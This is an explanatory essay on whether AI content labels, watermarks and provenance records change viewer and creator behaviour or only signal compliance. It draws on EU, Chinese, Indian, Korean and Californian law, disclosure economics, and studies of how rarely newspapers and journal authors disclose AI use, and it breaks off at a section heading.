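# Do Voluntary AI Transparency Labels Change Behavior or Only Signal Compliance?

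## What AI labels are and how they are supposed to work

An AI label is a visible or audible notice that AI made or altered a piece of content. It may be the words "AI-generated" beneath a video, an icon in the corner of a photograph, or a spoken sentence at the start of an audio clip. The largest social media platforms introduced such labels from about 2023, as realistic synthetic pictures, voices and video became cheap to make. Labelling laws followed and are now in force in the European Union, China, India and South Korea. California's law relies mainly on hidden marks. Elsewhere, and for much of what private individuals post, the creator and the platform decide whether a label appears.

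The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) presents the EU rules as a way to help people recognise AI content, thereby "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation". These effects are separate, since a viewer may learn that a video is synthetic and share it anyway. A company may also put an icon on everything it publishes without any viewer noticing. Whether labels change what people do or mainly let companies show compliance depends on several steps between the maker's software and the viewer's decision.

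### Labels, marks and provenance records

The law firm DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes marking, which puts a signal into content so that software can detect its artificial origin, from labelling, which shows people a notice.

A machine-readable mark is usually either metadata or a watermark. Metadata is information attached to a file, such as the date a camera adds to a photograph. A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as in the pixels of an image, the samples of a recording or the choice of words in a text. The pattern is too faint for people to perceive, but a matching detector can identify it.

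Metadata can also hold provenance, the record of how, when and with what tool somebody made and edited the content. The best-known format is Content Credentials, a standard from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera, editing program or image generator writes a short record of what it did, computes a digital fingerprint of the file, and signs the two together with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature against a public certificate to confirm who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since. The check doesn't show whether the picture is truthful, since a staged photograph can have a valid record. The record is also easy to lose, because a screenshot copies the picture without its metadata. A watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot, but it holds less information and needs the right detector. According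 to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, fact-checkers still have to upload an image to each AI provider's system separately to find out whether that system made it.

Marks and labels can exist without each other. Viewers can't see a hidden mark, so they learn nothing from it until a program reads it and displays a notice. When a creator ticks an "AI" box while posting a video, the video gets a label even if the file contains no hidden mark.

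Some visible labels describe origin, such as "Made with AI", while others warn of harm, such as "may mislead". *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four large platforms, cites design research on the trade-off between the two. An origin label rests on a technical fact, which a mark can supply automatically, but it applies equally to a fantasy landscape and a forged confession. A harm warning targets the forgery, but someone must first judge that the content misleads, and that judgement may be slow, disputed or wrong. AI-generated content and misleading content overlap only in part. A real video with a false caption misleads without any AI, and an AI-drawn diagram of the heart may be accurate, so a viewer who reads "AI-generated" as "false" will distrust some accurate content and trust some misleading content.

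### Three kinds of regime

Under a purely voluntary regime, no law requires anyone to label AI content. Platforms and AI companies write their own policies and can withdraw them. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that Gao and colleagues read the policies of 40 popular platforms in spring 2025 and found labelling of AI content in 18 of them. A voluntary scheme may still bind users, since a platform that chose to adopt a labelling rule can remove the posts of people who break it.

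Under a mandatory regime, the law specifies who must label what, and an authority can punish those who do not comply. China's regime is the clearest example.

In the EU, the duty to mark and label is binding, but firms can choose whether to sign a voluntary code that signatories can use to show they meet it. Firms therefore choose only how they comply and how they prove it. A long list of signatories may reflect a belief in labels or a wish for less scrutiny from the regulator.

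### What EU law requires

The central provision is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which imposes one duty on providers (the firms that supply AI systems) and another on deployers (the people and bodies that use them professionally). Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the wording now in force. Under Article 50(2), providers must ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text carry a machine-readable mark that makes their artificial origin detectable. The technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the state of the art. Providers need not mark output if the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input.

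Under Article 50(4), deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. They must also disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-written or AI-altered, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough. The notice must be clear and appear no later than the viewer's first exposure.

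The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The visible-label duty therefore depends on whether the content could deceive, although the label only has to mention the content's AI origin. To help authorities and firms apply such tests, the European Commission approved the text of its non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) on 20 July 2026. DLA Piper explains that the deepfake rule doesn't cover content that defies the laws of physics, because no reasonable viewer would take it for real. According to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission's examples of deepfakes include marketing images that make a product look different from reality, digital replicas of real persons,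 and effects that make actors look younger.

The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity. Rijsbosch and colleagues observe that this exemption could cover a large share of the people who make and spread AI content on social media. Under Article 50(4), a company that publishes a synthetic video of a politician must label it, but a private person who posts the same video for amusement or out of spite does not have to. The video may still break other laws.

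The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to begin marking. Deployers got no extension, so in the meantime a business had to label its deepfakes visibly even if its software supplier did not yet have to mark them. According to Faegre Drinker, images, audio and video generated before 2 August need no label, whereas for text the duty depends on the date of publication.

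Platforms come under a different law, the Digital Services Act of 2022. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create, for instance to elections or public health. One measure they might take, listed in Article 35(1)(k), is to mark deepfakes prominently and give users an easy way to flag them. The article describes this content in terms very close to the AI Act's definition of a deepfake. Rijsbosch and colleagues class the measure as a clear expectation, not a direct legal obligation. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections strengthen that expectation by recommending that platforms label deepfakes and keep the label in place when users reshare them. Neither the Digital Services Act nor its guidance specifies what the label should look like or how platforms should detect the content. EU law is therefore stricter about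 labeling content when it is generated than when it appears on platforms, where most people encounter deepfakes.

### The Code of Practice

The European Commission published the final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* on 10 June 2026. Six independent experts led the drafting, which involved more than 187 participants. The Code describes adherence as voluntary and says it adds nothing to the AI Act's obligations. Companies may sign the section for providers, the section for deployers, or both. According to Slaughter and May, the Code uses "will" for mandatory measures, "encouraged" for recommended ones, and "may" for optional ones.

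The main commitment for providers is to mark content in layers. The drafters concluded that no single technique yet meets all four of the Act's requirements, so signatories must generally combine digitally signed, time-stamped metadata with an imperceptible watermark. The Code does not name a metadata standard, but according to IPTC only C2PA fits the description. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that signatories must watermark free-form text, which cannot hold metadata, only if the passage is longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Signatories also agree to preserve existing metadata marks on material that users input, as far as technically possible, and to forbid users from removing them. They must offer a detection tool, in principle free of charge. They must also make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027, so that fact-checkers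 no longer have to try each company's tool.

Deployers who sign the Code commit to labels that people can recognise at once without clicking, that stay visible long enough, and that normally sit inside the content. Audio without a screen needs a spoken disclaimer. The first draft had a common taxonomy separating "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content. The final Code drops it and offers three optional EU icons: one for fully generated content, one for modified content, and a basic one that leads to further details. Freshfields notes that in user tests across several member states, icons with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clear.

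In July 2026 the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, judged the Code adequate for demonstrating compliance. But a recital in the Digital Omnibus states that such codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", and Faegre Drinker stresses that signing is no safe harbour, since national authorities may still investigate what a signatory does. The benefit of signing is procedural. The Commission has said that enforcement for signatories will focus on their adherence to the Code. A firm that does not sign must satisfy the authorities that its own measures are adequate, and it can expect more requests for information and detailed comparisons with the Code. The drafters also face pressure, because Article 50(7) lets the Commission write binding common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

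### Labelling laws elsewhere

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued labelling measures in March 2025, which took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must add visible labels and hidden metadata to the content they generate. Platforms must check uploads for that metadata and label content they find or suspect to be AI-generated.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires businesses to tell users in advance that a product runs on generative AI, identify its output as AI-generated, and give clear notice of output that people could mistake for reality.

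India's amended rules for online intermediaries came into force on 20 February 2026. According to Nishith Desai Associates, synthetic material needs a prominent label, and the largest social media services must ask users whether their content is synthetic and must verify their answers. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* adds that platforms have three hours to remove unlawful content after it is flagged to them.

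When California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, large AI providers had to embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, give users the option of a visible one, and supply a free detection tool (Morgan Lewis, 2026). On 30 September the state enacted Senate Bill 1000, which took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the bill kept the hidden disclosure, abolished the visible option, and extended the law to providers with fewer than a million monthly users. In the bill's findings, the legislature argued that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust (CalMatters, 2026). From 1 January 2027, Assembly Bill 2713 requires large platforms to detect provenance data in standard formats and show users whether it identifies content as AI-made, and bars them from knowingly removing it (CalMatters,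 2026). Makers of cameras and other recording devices take on duties in 2028.

Under this Act, California will require platforms to display any provenance data they find, but it will not require a business to label its own deepfakes. The EU requires businesses to label their deepfakes but does not require platforms to display the provenance data they find.

### The chain from mark to judgement

However the law divides the work, a label has to pass through four steps before it can affect a viewer. Somebody marks the content or declares it as AI-made. The platform turns that mark or declaration into a visible label. The viewer notices the label. Finally, the viewer judges the content differently because of it. Each step can fail, and each depends on the one before. The reach of a labelling scheme, meaning the share of relevant views in which the label alters somebody's judgement, is therefore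 a product:

reach = share marked or declared × share of those displayed × share of those noticed × share of those in which judgement changes

Suppose the shares are 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. These are assumed values, chosen only to show the arithmetic. Out of 100 views of AI content that ought to carry a label, 60 are of content with a mark or declaration, 48 come with a label on the screen, 24 viewers notice it, and 12 think differently as a result:

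0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12

In this example, the label does nothing in 88 views out of 100, even though no single step looks disastrous. The product can never exceed its smallest factor, so improving a step that already works well adds little. Reach would rise only from 0.12 to 0.15 if platforms displayed every mark they received, but it would double to 0.24 if every viewer noticed the label. The first two factors multiply to give coverage, here 0.48, which is the part that companies and regulators can most easily count.

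A scheme's average can also look acceptable when its labels reach very little of the deceptive content they are meant to address. Suppose that 90 of the 100 views are of harmless content, which its makers mark at a rate of 0.65, and ten are of deceptive content, marked at a rate of 0.15. The overall share marked is still 0.6, but reach for the deceptive content is 0.15 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.03.

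The formula has two further limits. It counts any change of judgement as a success, even when a viewer stops believing an accurate AI-made diagram. It also leaves out the 52 views with no label on the screen. People may take the missing label to mean that the content is real, an inference researchers call implied authenticity, so a label that informs some viewers may mislead others.

Labels may also work in two ways that do not depend on influencing viewers. First, people may change what they do because they will have to disclose it. For example, an advertiser who would be embarrassed by an "AI-generated" notice can hire a photographer. Second, people who intend to deceive may give up if marks make their work easier to detect or trace, although they may instead switch to a tool that leaves no mark. Either effect could be large even if labels reach few viewers, and studies that only show labels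 to viewers would miss both.

### Two accounts of disclosure

Scholars of older disclosure rules have argued for decades over when such policies work. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil give the best-known conditional answer in *Full Disclosure* (2007), which builds on a study with Elena Fagotto of eight American systems, including financial reporting, nutrition labels and notices of workplace hazards. In their account, an organisation releases information, users make different choices because of it, and the organisation notices and improves its conduct. This cycle works only if the information becomes part of routines on both sides. Users must find it valuable, understand it, and receive it in a form and at a time that suit a decision they are already making. Organisations must be able to see how users respond and have a reason to care.

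A hygiene grade in a restaurant window fits the first half of this account well, because diners see it as they decide where to eat. AI labels fit it less well, because people see them while scrolling, when many of them are not deciding anything. The labels fit the second half even worse. Creators can watch their audience figures closely, so they will soon notice if labelled posts do worse. While a restaurant that must display its grade can respond only by cleaning the kitchen or putting up with the loss, a creator whose label is voluntary has the easier option of leaving it off.

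Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are much more pessimistic. In "The Failure of Mandated Disclosure" (2011) and the book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that mandated disclosure usually fails, and that better drafting will not fix it, because it requires too much of everyone involved. Lawmakers must identify the right information, disclosers must convey it properly, and ordinary people must read it, understand it and use it to make a better choice. Most people do not want to study every decision this closely. Long notices overload them, and even short ones accumulate and compete for their attention. Lawmakers keep writing mandates because disclosure looks inexpensive and offends few people, and it can take the place of rules that would protect the public better.

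Most of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's examples are long documents about hard choices, such as loan terms, consent forms and privacy policies. An AI label of one or two words avoids the problem of length, but labels can still accumulate, because more and more content could qualify for one as AI enters ordinary editing and writing tools. Viewers must also still work out what to do with the information. The two accounts differ on whether good design can fix these weaknesses. Fung, Graham and Weil would expect success to vary with the setting and the timing of the label, while Ben-Shahar and Schneider would expect disappointment almost everywhere.

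### Changed behavior and symbolic compliance

A label, or the duty to apply one, has changed behavior if somebody acts differently than they would have without it. A viewer might check a source, decide not to share a forgery, or refuse to send money to a caller using a cloned voice. A change in belief is a step toward such actions, and it is useful only if people's confidence in content comes closer to matching how often such content is authentic or true. Disclosers change their behavior when they label material they used to leave unlabeled, or stop making material they would rather not label. Evidence of change among deceivers would be fewer deceptions or ones that take more money or effort, but not a mere switch to another tool.

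Symbolic compliance means adopting the visible form of a rule or code without the conduct its drafters wanted. Examples would be signing the Code but leaving output unmarked, using an icon too faint to notice, or carefully labeling cartoons but not realistic forgeries. Each step between the provider and the viewer has to be judged separately, because a later failure may not be the provider's fault. A provider may watermark and sign every file as promised, but if a platform discards the metadata on upload, the provider has still complied in substance even though the viewer sees no label.

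The EU's editorial exemption shows how hard it can be to tell a change in behavior from a show of compliance. A publisher does not have to label AI-written news if its editors properly review it and take responsibility for it. A publisher that hires editors who catch errors because of this rule has changed its behavior, even though no label appears. Another publisher might just have someone click "approve", though Faegre Drinker reports that such pro-forma review does not qualify for the exemption. But according to Freshfields, the Code requires a publisher only to name the person responsible and document its arrangements, not to record each review, so the two publishers' records could look the same.

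## Why creators disclose AI use or stay silent

A labelling scheme covers only the AI content that somebody marks or declares. Software can add some marks automatically, but much content gets a label only if its creator discloses using AI. In the older audits that Rijsbosch and colleagues review, creators had applied most of the labels on social platforms. Readers of a newspaper column usually have to rely on the author to say whether AI was used. Economists studied the choice between disclosure and silence long before generative AI existed, and their best-known result predicts that almost everyone will disclose, even if no law requires it.

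### The unravelling argument

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why sellers who can prove the quality of their goods have a reason to disclose it. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers pay according to the quality they expect. Each seller knows the quality of its own goods and can either prove it or stay silent. If buyers assume that a silent seller is average, they expect a quality of 50, so every seller above 50 gains by disclosing. The sellers who stay silent then average 25. Once buyers realize this, they lower their estimate to 25, and every seller above 25 discloses. The estimate keeps halving in this way. The process, which economists call unravelling, ends only when buyers expect silent sellers to have a quality of 0, at which point every seller except the very worst gains by disclosing.

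The argument holds only if disclosure takes little money or effort and buyers can verify it. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information, or they will assume that a silent seller doesn't have it. And they must be suspicious of silence.

Relaxing any of these conditions can stop the process early. If proof costs 10, a seller of quality 20 keeps 10 after disclosing. Silence brings the same amount if everyone below 20 stays silent and buyers assume that silent sellers have an average quality of 10. The bottom fifth of sellers therefore never disclose. If proof is free, but half the buyers always assume that silent sellers have a quality of 50 while the other half reason correctly, the bottom third stay silent. The buyers who reason correctly estimate silent sellers' quality at 16.7, which makes the average estimate across all buyers 33.3, so a seller below that level does better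 by staying silent.

### Salad dressing and secret numbers

Economists could test the prediction when the US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act made previously voluntary nutrition labels compulsory on most foods. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) compared label information and supermarket scanner data on salad dressings from before and after the change. When labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one, but most of the higher-fat dressings did not. Unravelling was therefore only partial. Fat content still varied widely among the unlabelled dressings, and the fattiest ones lost significant sales once labels became compulsory.

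That loss could have occurred even if shoppers had not been naive. A shopper who correctly assumed that an unlabelled dressing had the average fat content of unlabelled dressings would still have underestimated the fat in the fattiest ones. The theory has more trouble explaining why makers of the leaner unlabelled dressings didn't label them, although a label was cheap and credible. Perhaps enough shoppers read nothing into a missing label, but sales data can't show what shoppers believed.

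*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested disclosure in a laboratory game for two players. The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. If unravelling were complete, senders would show every number above 1 and receivers would read silence as 1.

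Senders instead showed the high numbers and withheld the low ones. They had good reason to, since their stated expectations of what receivers would guess were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those expectations. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Social media users get very little such feedback, since nobody tells them afterwards which unlabelled pictures were synthetic.

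### Why "made with AI" reverses the argument

Unlike a low-fat label on a dressing, an AI label often reflects badly on the person who applies it, because viewers may infer less effort, skill or reliability. The creators who would benefit from disclosure are those who did not use AI. If all of them could prove it, audiences would come to read silence as a sign of AI, and unravelling would proceed as Grossman and Milgrom described. But a writer has no easy way to prove that a text is human work, and anyone can type "written by a human" above a chatbot's output, so silence remains ambiguous.

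Evidence suggests that audiences do not assume AI was used when a creator says nothing about it. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave American participants one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The story appeared with a human author's name, Claude's name or no author line. Participants then estimated how long the author had spent on it. The geometric mean of their estimates, which limits the influence of extreme answers, was 148 minutes under the human name, 75 minutes with no author line and 6 minutes under Claude's name. The difference between the unlabelled and human-labelled stories was not statistically significant, while estimates for the unlabelled stories were far higher than for the AI-labelled ones.

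*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers to see what readers write unprompted. Only 4.4% of the reviews included a suspicion that AI had written the book. The share was 35% (13 of 37) for books about generative AI, but below 6% in each of the other seven categories. Some reviewers may have had suspicions they did not mention, but these were dissatisfied customers looking for faults, and few suggested that AI authorship was one.

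Creators therefore benefit from staying silent about AI use, because audiences penalize the label and do not impose the same penalty on silence.

Photographs are a more promising case, because a camera that signs its files with Content Credentials gives the photographer something close to proof that a picture came from a camera. Such proof is valuable in journalism and insurance, so honest photographers have a reason to disclose, and audiences could learn to doubt pictures without it. The more genuine pictures are signed, the more reason there is to doubt an unsigned one. Suppose that 90 of every 100 pictures are genuine and ten are synthetic, and that only genuine pictures can carry a camera's signature. If a tenth of the genuine pictures are signed, 81 genuine and ten synthetic pictures are unsigned, so an unsigned picture has an 11% chance of being synthetic, barely more than the 10% for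 pictures in general. If nine-tenths of the genuine pictures are signed, nine genuine and ten synthetic pictures are unsigned, and the chance rises to 53%.

Unravelling in photography depends on cameras that sign their pictures becoming common and on platforms keeping the records attached. As long as most phones don't sign their pictures, or a screenshot removes the signature, honest photographers will often have no signature to show, so a missing one is weak evidence of AI use.

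### The disclosure condition

Someone who has used AI and is deciding whether to admit it can compare two losses. Labelling costs the creator a certain amount of audience, L. Silence costs nothing unless somebody finds out, which happens with probability q. The creator then pays a fine F and loses reputation worth R. For a creator who cares only about average income, disclosure is worthwhile if

q(F + R) ≥ L

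Suppose that L is 100, F + R is 1,000 and q is 0.05, with every loss measured in the same unit of income. Silence has an expected cost of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, half the cost of labelling, so the creator is better off staying silent. The two costs become equal when q reaches 100 ÷ 1,000 = 0.1. With q still at 0.05, a regulator could make them equal by doubling F + R to 2,000, or a platform could do so by designing a label that drives away half as much of the audience.

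L also differs greatly between creators. A campaign that fabricates a rival's confession in a political advertisement would lose nearly all of the video's value by labelling it honestly. If L is 900 instead of 100, q must reach 0.9 before disclosure becomes the better choice, so a level of detection that persuades ordinary advertisers to label can fail to persuade forgers. An artist whose followers enjoy synthetic video loses little or nothing by labelling it and may do so without any enforcement. Voluntary labels will therefore tend to appear on content whose makers have no reason to hide its origin, a pattern known as selective disclosure.

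The condition leaves out conscience and the option of not using AI. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, include that option in a formal model with otherwise similar factors: the accuracy of a platform's detector, the discount viewers apply to labelled content, the further loss of trust when the platform exposes a silent creator, and a penalty. They conclude that a disclosure rule is best for the platform only when AI content is valuable but not dominant and AI's cost savings are substantial but not overwhelming. When AI output is poor, the rule mainly discourages people from using it. When AI output is very good, the rule holds back good work, and the platform does best by moving from strict deterrence to partial screening and eventually to no enforcement. Creators as a group earn less under the rule even where the platform gains.

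These conclusions depend on viewers continuing to value content less when it is labelled. If labels had almost no effect on how viewers valued content, creators would have little reason to hide AI use and platforms would need little enforcement.

### How much a label costs the discloser

The broadest evidence of a penalty for disclosure comes from 13 preregistered experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, with more than 3,000 participants. According to Dibia's summary, disclosing AI use reduced trust because it made the work seem less legitimate, whether or not participants already suspected AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reports that trust in the discloser fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. A legal duty to disclose can therefore penalise silence, but it does not protect those who comply from losing trust.

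The evidence on how disclosure affects audience behavior is less uniform than the evidence on trust. Wu and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which Luo and colleagues found that customers responded similarly to human and chatbot sales agents until they learned that the agent was a chatbot, after which purchases fell significantly. For social media, Rijsbosch and colleagues cite Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) and Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026) as evidence that engagement can decline when content has an AI label, and add that this could discourage disclosure. However, LeeYouk cites an experiment in which a label did not significantly change the engagement that participants reported. Reported engagement may differ from what people do in a feed, where they can easily move on to the next post.

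The short-fiction experiment by Todasco and Cesare found no reliable penalty for naming an AI author. On a 1-to-7 scale combining creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend, the stories averaged 4.72 under the human name, 4.52 under Claude's and 4.37 with no author line. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the unlabelled stories scored lowest, the opposite of what a creator who hides AI use would hope for. But the analysis covered only 254 people in three groups, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one. Readers with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend the stories under the human name, while those with a high opinion showed no such preference. A creator's L may therefore depend as much on their audience as on their work.

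The harm from disclosure also depends on what the label implies about the human contribution. Brüns and Meißner (2024), reviewed by Wu and colleagues, found that disclosure hurt a brand most when AI had fully replaced human work, and that presenting AI as an assistant softened the reaction. Viewers can't tell from a plain "AI" label which of these happened. LeeYouk interviewed a creator of finance and economics posts on Instagram who used AI to extend magazine images to fit the layout. The creator considered these edits minor, had not disclosed them, and feared that viewers would see an AI label, assume the whole post was synthetic and scroll past. One interview can't establish how common this fear is, but it shows that the loss a creator expects matters more to the decision than the actual loss.

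More detailed labels may help creators explain their work but reduce readers' trust. In LeeYouk's own trial of a system that records which regions of an image AI altered and why, the 15 creators said that it helped them explain their work precisely. LeeYouk also cites an experiment on news in which detailed disclosures led readers to check sources more but reduced their trust and subscriptions, although the same readers said they preferred the detail. A newspaper could therefore lose more subscriptions with a detailed label than with a vague one, even if the detailed label is better for readers.

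### Newspapers

American newspapers are a test case for what happens when q and F are both low. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged 9.1% of them as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven disclosed AI use. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI use, 12 allowed it and two prohibited it.

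False alarms are unlikely to explain much of this, since the detector flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when ChatGPT had barely appeared. A more serious objection is that the detector can't show how an author used AI. It classed 43% of the flagged articles as a mixture of human and AI writing, and some of those authors may have used a chatbot only to polish their prose and not thought that worth mentioning. The 3.5% disclosure rate is therefore a good measure of how rarely readers learn that AI was involved, but a poor one of dishonesty.

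Newspapers have a clear reason to expect readers to trust them less if they disclose AI use. Russell and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of Americans said they would feel less confident about a news article if they knew that AI had written it. Their fact-checking suggests that this reaction is partly justified. They manually reviewed 100 articles that the detector classed as AI-generated and 100 that it classed as human-written, and found at least one unsupported or false claim in 41% of the first group and 5% of the second. Newspapers had the most to lose from labeling the articles on which a label would have been most useful to readers.

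Dibia describes a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who ran an AI-text detector on 14,419 self-published works of genre fiction and matched them to Amazon sales records. Books with substantial AI text sold on a commercial scale and took top positions from books without it. None of the books with substantial AI text carried an AI disclosure.

### Journal articles under disclosure policies

Unlike newspapers, most academic journals have a written rule on AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% had an AI policy, which almost always required authors to disclose AI use. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found a disclosure of AI writing help in 76. Signs of AI use in abstracts grew at about the same pace in journals with and without policies. Two-thirds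 of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy, which is roughly the share expected by chance if journals with and without policies published similar numbers of papers per journal.

Other researchers have counted disclosures at particular publishers. The BMJ Group has required authors to disclose and describe AI use since April 2024, and *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) counts the resulting disclosures. The JAMA Network directly asked everyone who submitted a manuscript about AI use, and *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) analyses their answers. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) searches the acknowledgments of articles published in *JAMA Network Open* for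 disclosures. Two studies are narrower. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* is limited to that field, and *Lexical Diffusion* covers a single ophthalmology journal.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 75,172 papers published since 2023 | 0.1% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | 7,251 published articles, January 2022 to March 2025 | 0.2% |
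| *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* | 2,046 published empirical articles | 2.5% |
| Perlis and colleagues | 82,829 submissions to 13 journals, September 2023 to May 2025 | 2.7% |
| *Lexical Diffusion* | 633 published articles | 4.4% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | 25,114 submissions to 49 journals, April to November 2024 | 5.7% |

These shares include authors who used no AI and had nothing to disclose, so they need to be compared with actual use. AlFayyad and colleagues cite surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI in their research, although that covers much more than preparing a manuscript. He and Bu estimate from word patterns that in early 2025 about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. Wolfrath and colleagues found disclosures in six (3.1%) of the 195 articles that a detector flagged.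 This figure is uncertain because many of the 195 may be false alarms. The detector flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before chatbots were popular, compared with 2.7% over the whole period.

Data from the American Association for Cancer Research allow a firmer comparison. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale found probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted to the association's journals in 2024, using a detector that had flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT. Fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although the publisher required it, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Price's *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (2025). That rate is far higher than one in 40, but most authors still ignored a compulsory question or answered it wrongly.

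Some creators probably stay silent because they fear a penalty. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that journals rarely explain how they will treat a disclosure, so authors may worry that reviewers will score a well-written manuscript lower once they know that AI helped. Evanko and Di Natale found that manuscripts with AI text were substantially more likely to be rejected before peer review. Rejection was associated with the AI text itself, not with disclosing it, and weaker manuscripts may contain more AI text. Still, the finding is unlikely to encourage authors who hear of it to disclose their AI use.

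Another reason authors stay silent is confusion about the rules. Matsubara observes that many journals require disclosure when authors use AI to "revise" or "edit" but not when they use it to check grammar, yet a chatbot that smooths a paragraph does both. The social norm is also unclear. In a *Nature* survey of 5,229 academics, discussed in *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026), more than 90% considered AI editing and translation acceptable under at least some conditions. Authors who see nothing wrong with such help may not think they need to report it. Among those who did disclose AI use to the BMJ Group's journals, 87% had used it to improve their writing, so a clearer rule would mostly reveal more of this kind of help.

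Disclosure is becoming more common from a very low base. In He and Bu's sample, the rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025, and declarations to the JAMA Network journals rose from 1.6% of manuscripts in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. He and Bu suggest that policies may be leading some authors to declare AI use they would once have kept quiet. But AI use also grew over the same period, which would increase disclosures even if authors were no more candid.

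How a journal asks about AI use may also affect disclosure. Authors declared AI use in 4.1% of manuscripts submitted to *JAMA Network Open*, whereas Wolfrath and colleagues found a disclosure in only 0.2% of the articles it published. Much of the gap arises because the second figure covers only writing help and includes articles from before the journal had a rule. The submission process may also contribute, because the journal asks every author directly and the answer goes first to an editor rather than the public.

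## What companies do when they join voluntary schemes

Companies invited to sign a code or display a seal face a choice much like the individual creator's, but signing is a promise about everything they do afterwards rather than a disclosure about one piece of work. Outsiders see the signature at once but may wait years to learn whether the company kept its promise. Some environmental and privacy schemes have run long enough for researchers to compare members with non-members.

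### Two accounts of joining

One explanation for why companies join voluntary schemes is that good performers want recognition. A company that already controls its pollution or watermarks its images can meet a code's terms at little extra cost, and membership helps customers and regulators distinguish it from its rivals. A competing explanation is that poor performers join because they have the most to fear from regulators, journalists and lawsuits, and belonging to a respected scheme would reduce some of that scrutiny.

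Which account holds depends largely on whether the scheme punishes members that don't comply. Suppose membership is worth 50 to any company, and complying with the code costs a clean company 10 and a dirty one 80. If auditors expel members that don't comply, the clean company gains 40 by joining and the dirty one would lose 30, so only the clean one joins. Without auditors, the dirty company can sign, skip the work and keep the 50. Economists call it adverse selection when a scheme attracts the members it should keep out, and moral hazard when members have little reason to make an effort once they are in.

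Sociologists offer an explanation that involves less calculation. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in "Institutionalized Organizations" (1977) that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because people expect a proper organisation to have them. These bring legitimacy whether or not they improve the work. When a policy would get in the way of the work, it stays on paper, staff carry on as before, and managers avoid looking too closely. Symbolic compliance can arise in the same way, without any deceit. A company may publish a policy on AI content and sincerely believe it has dealt with the matter, although the engineers who build its image generator have never read the policy.

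### Responsible Care

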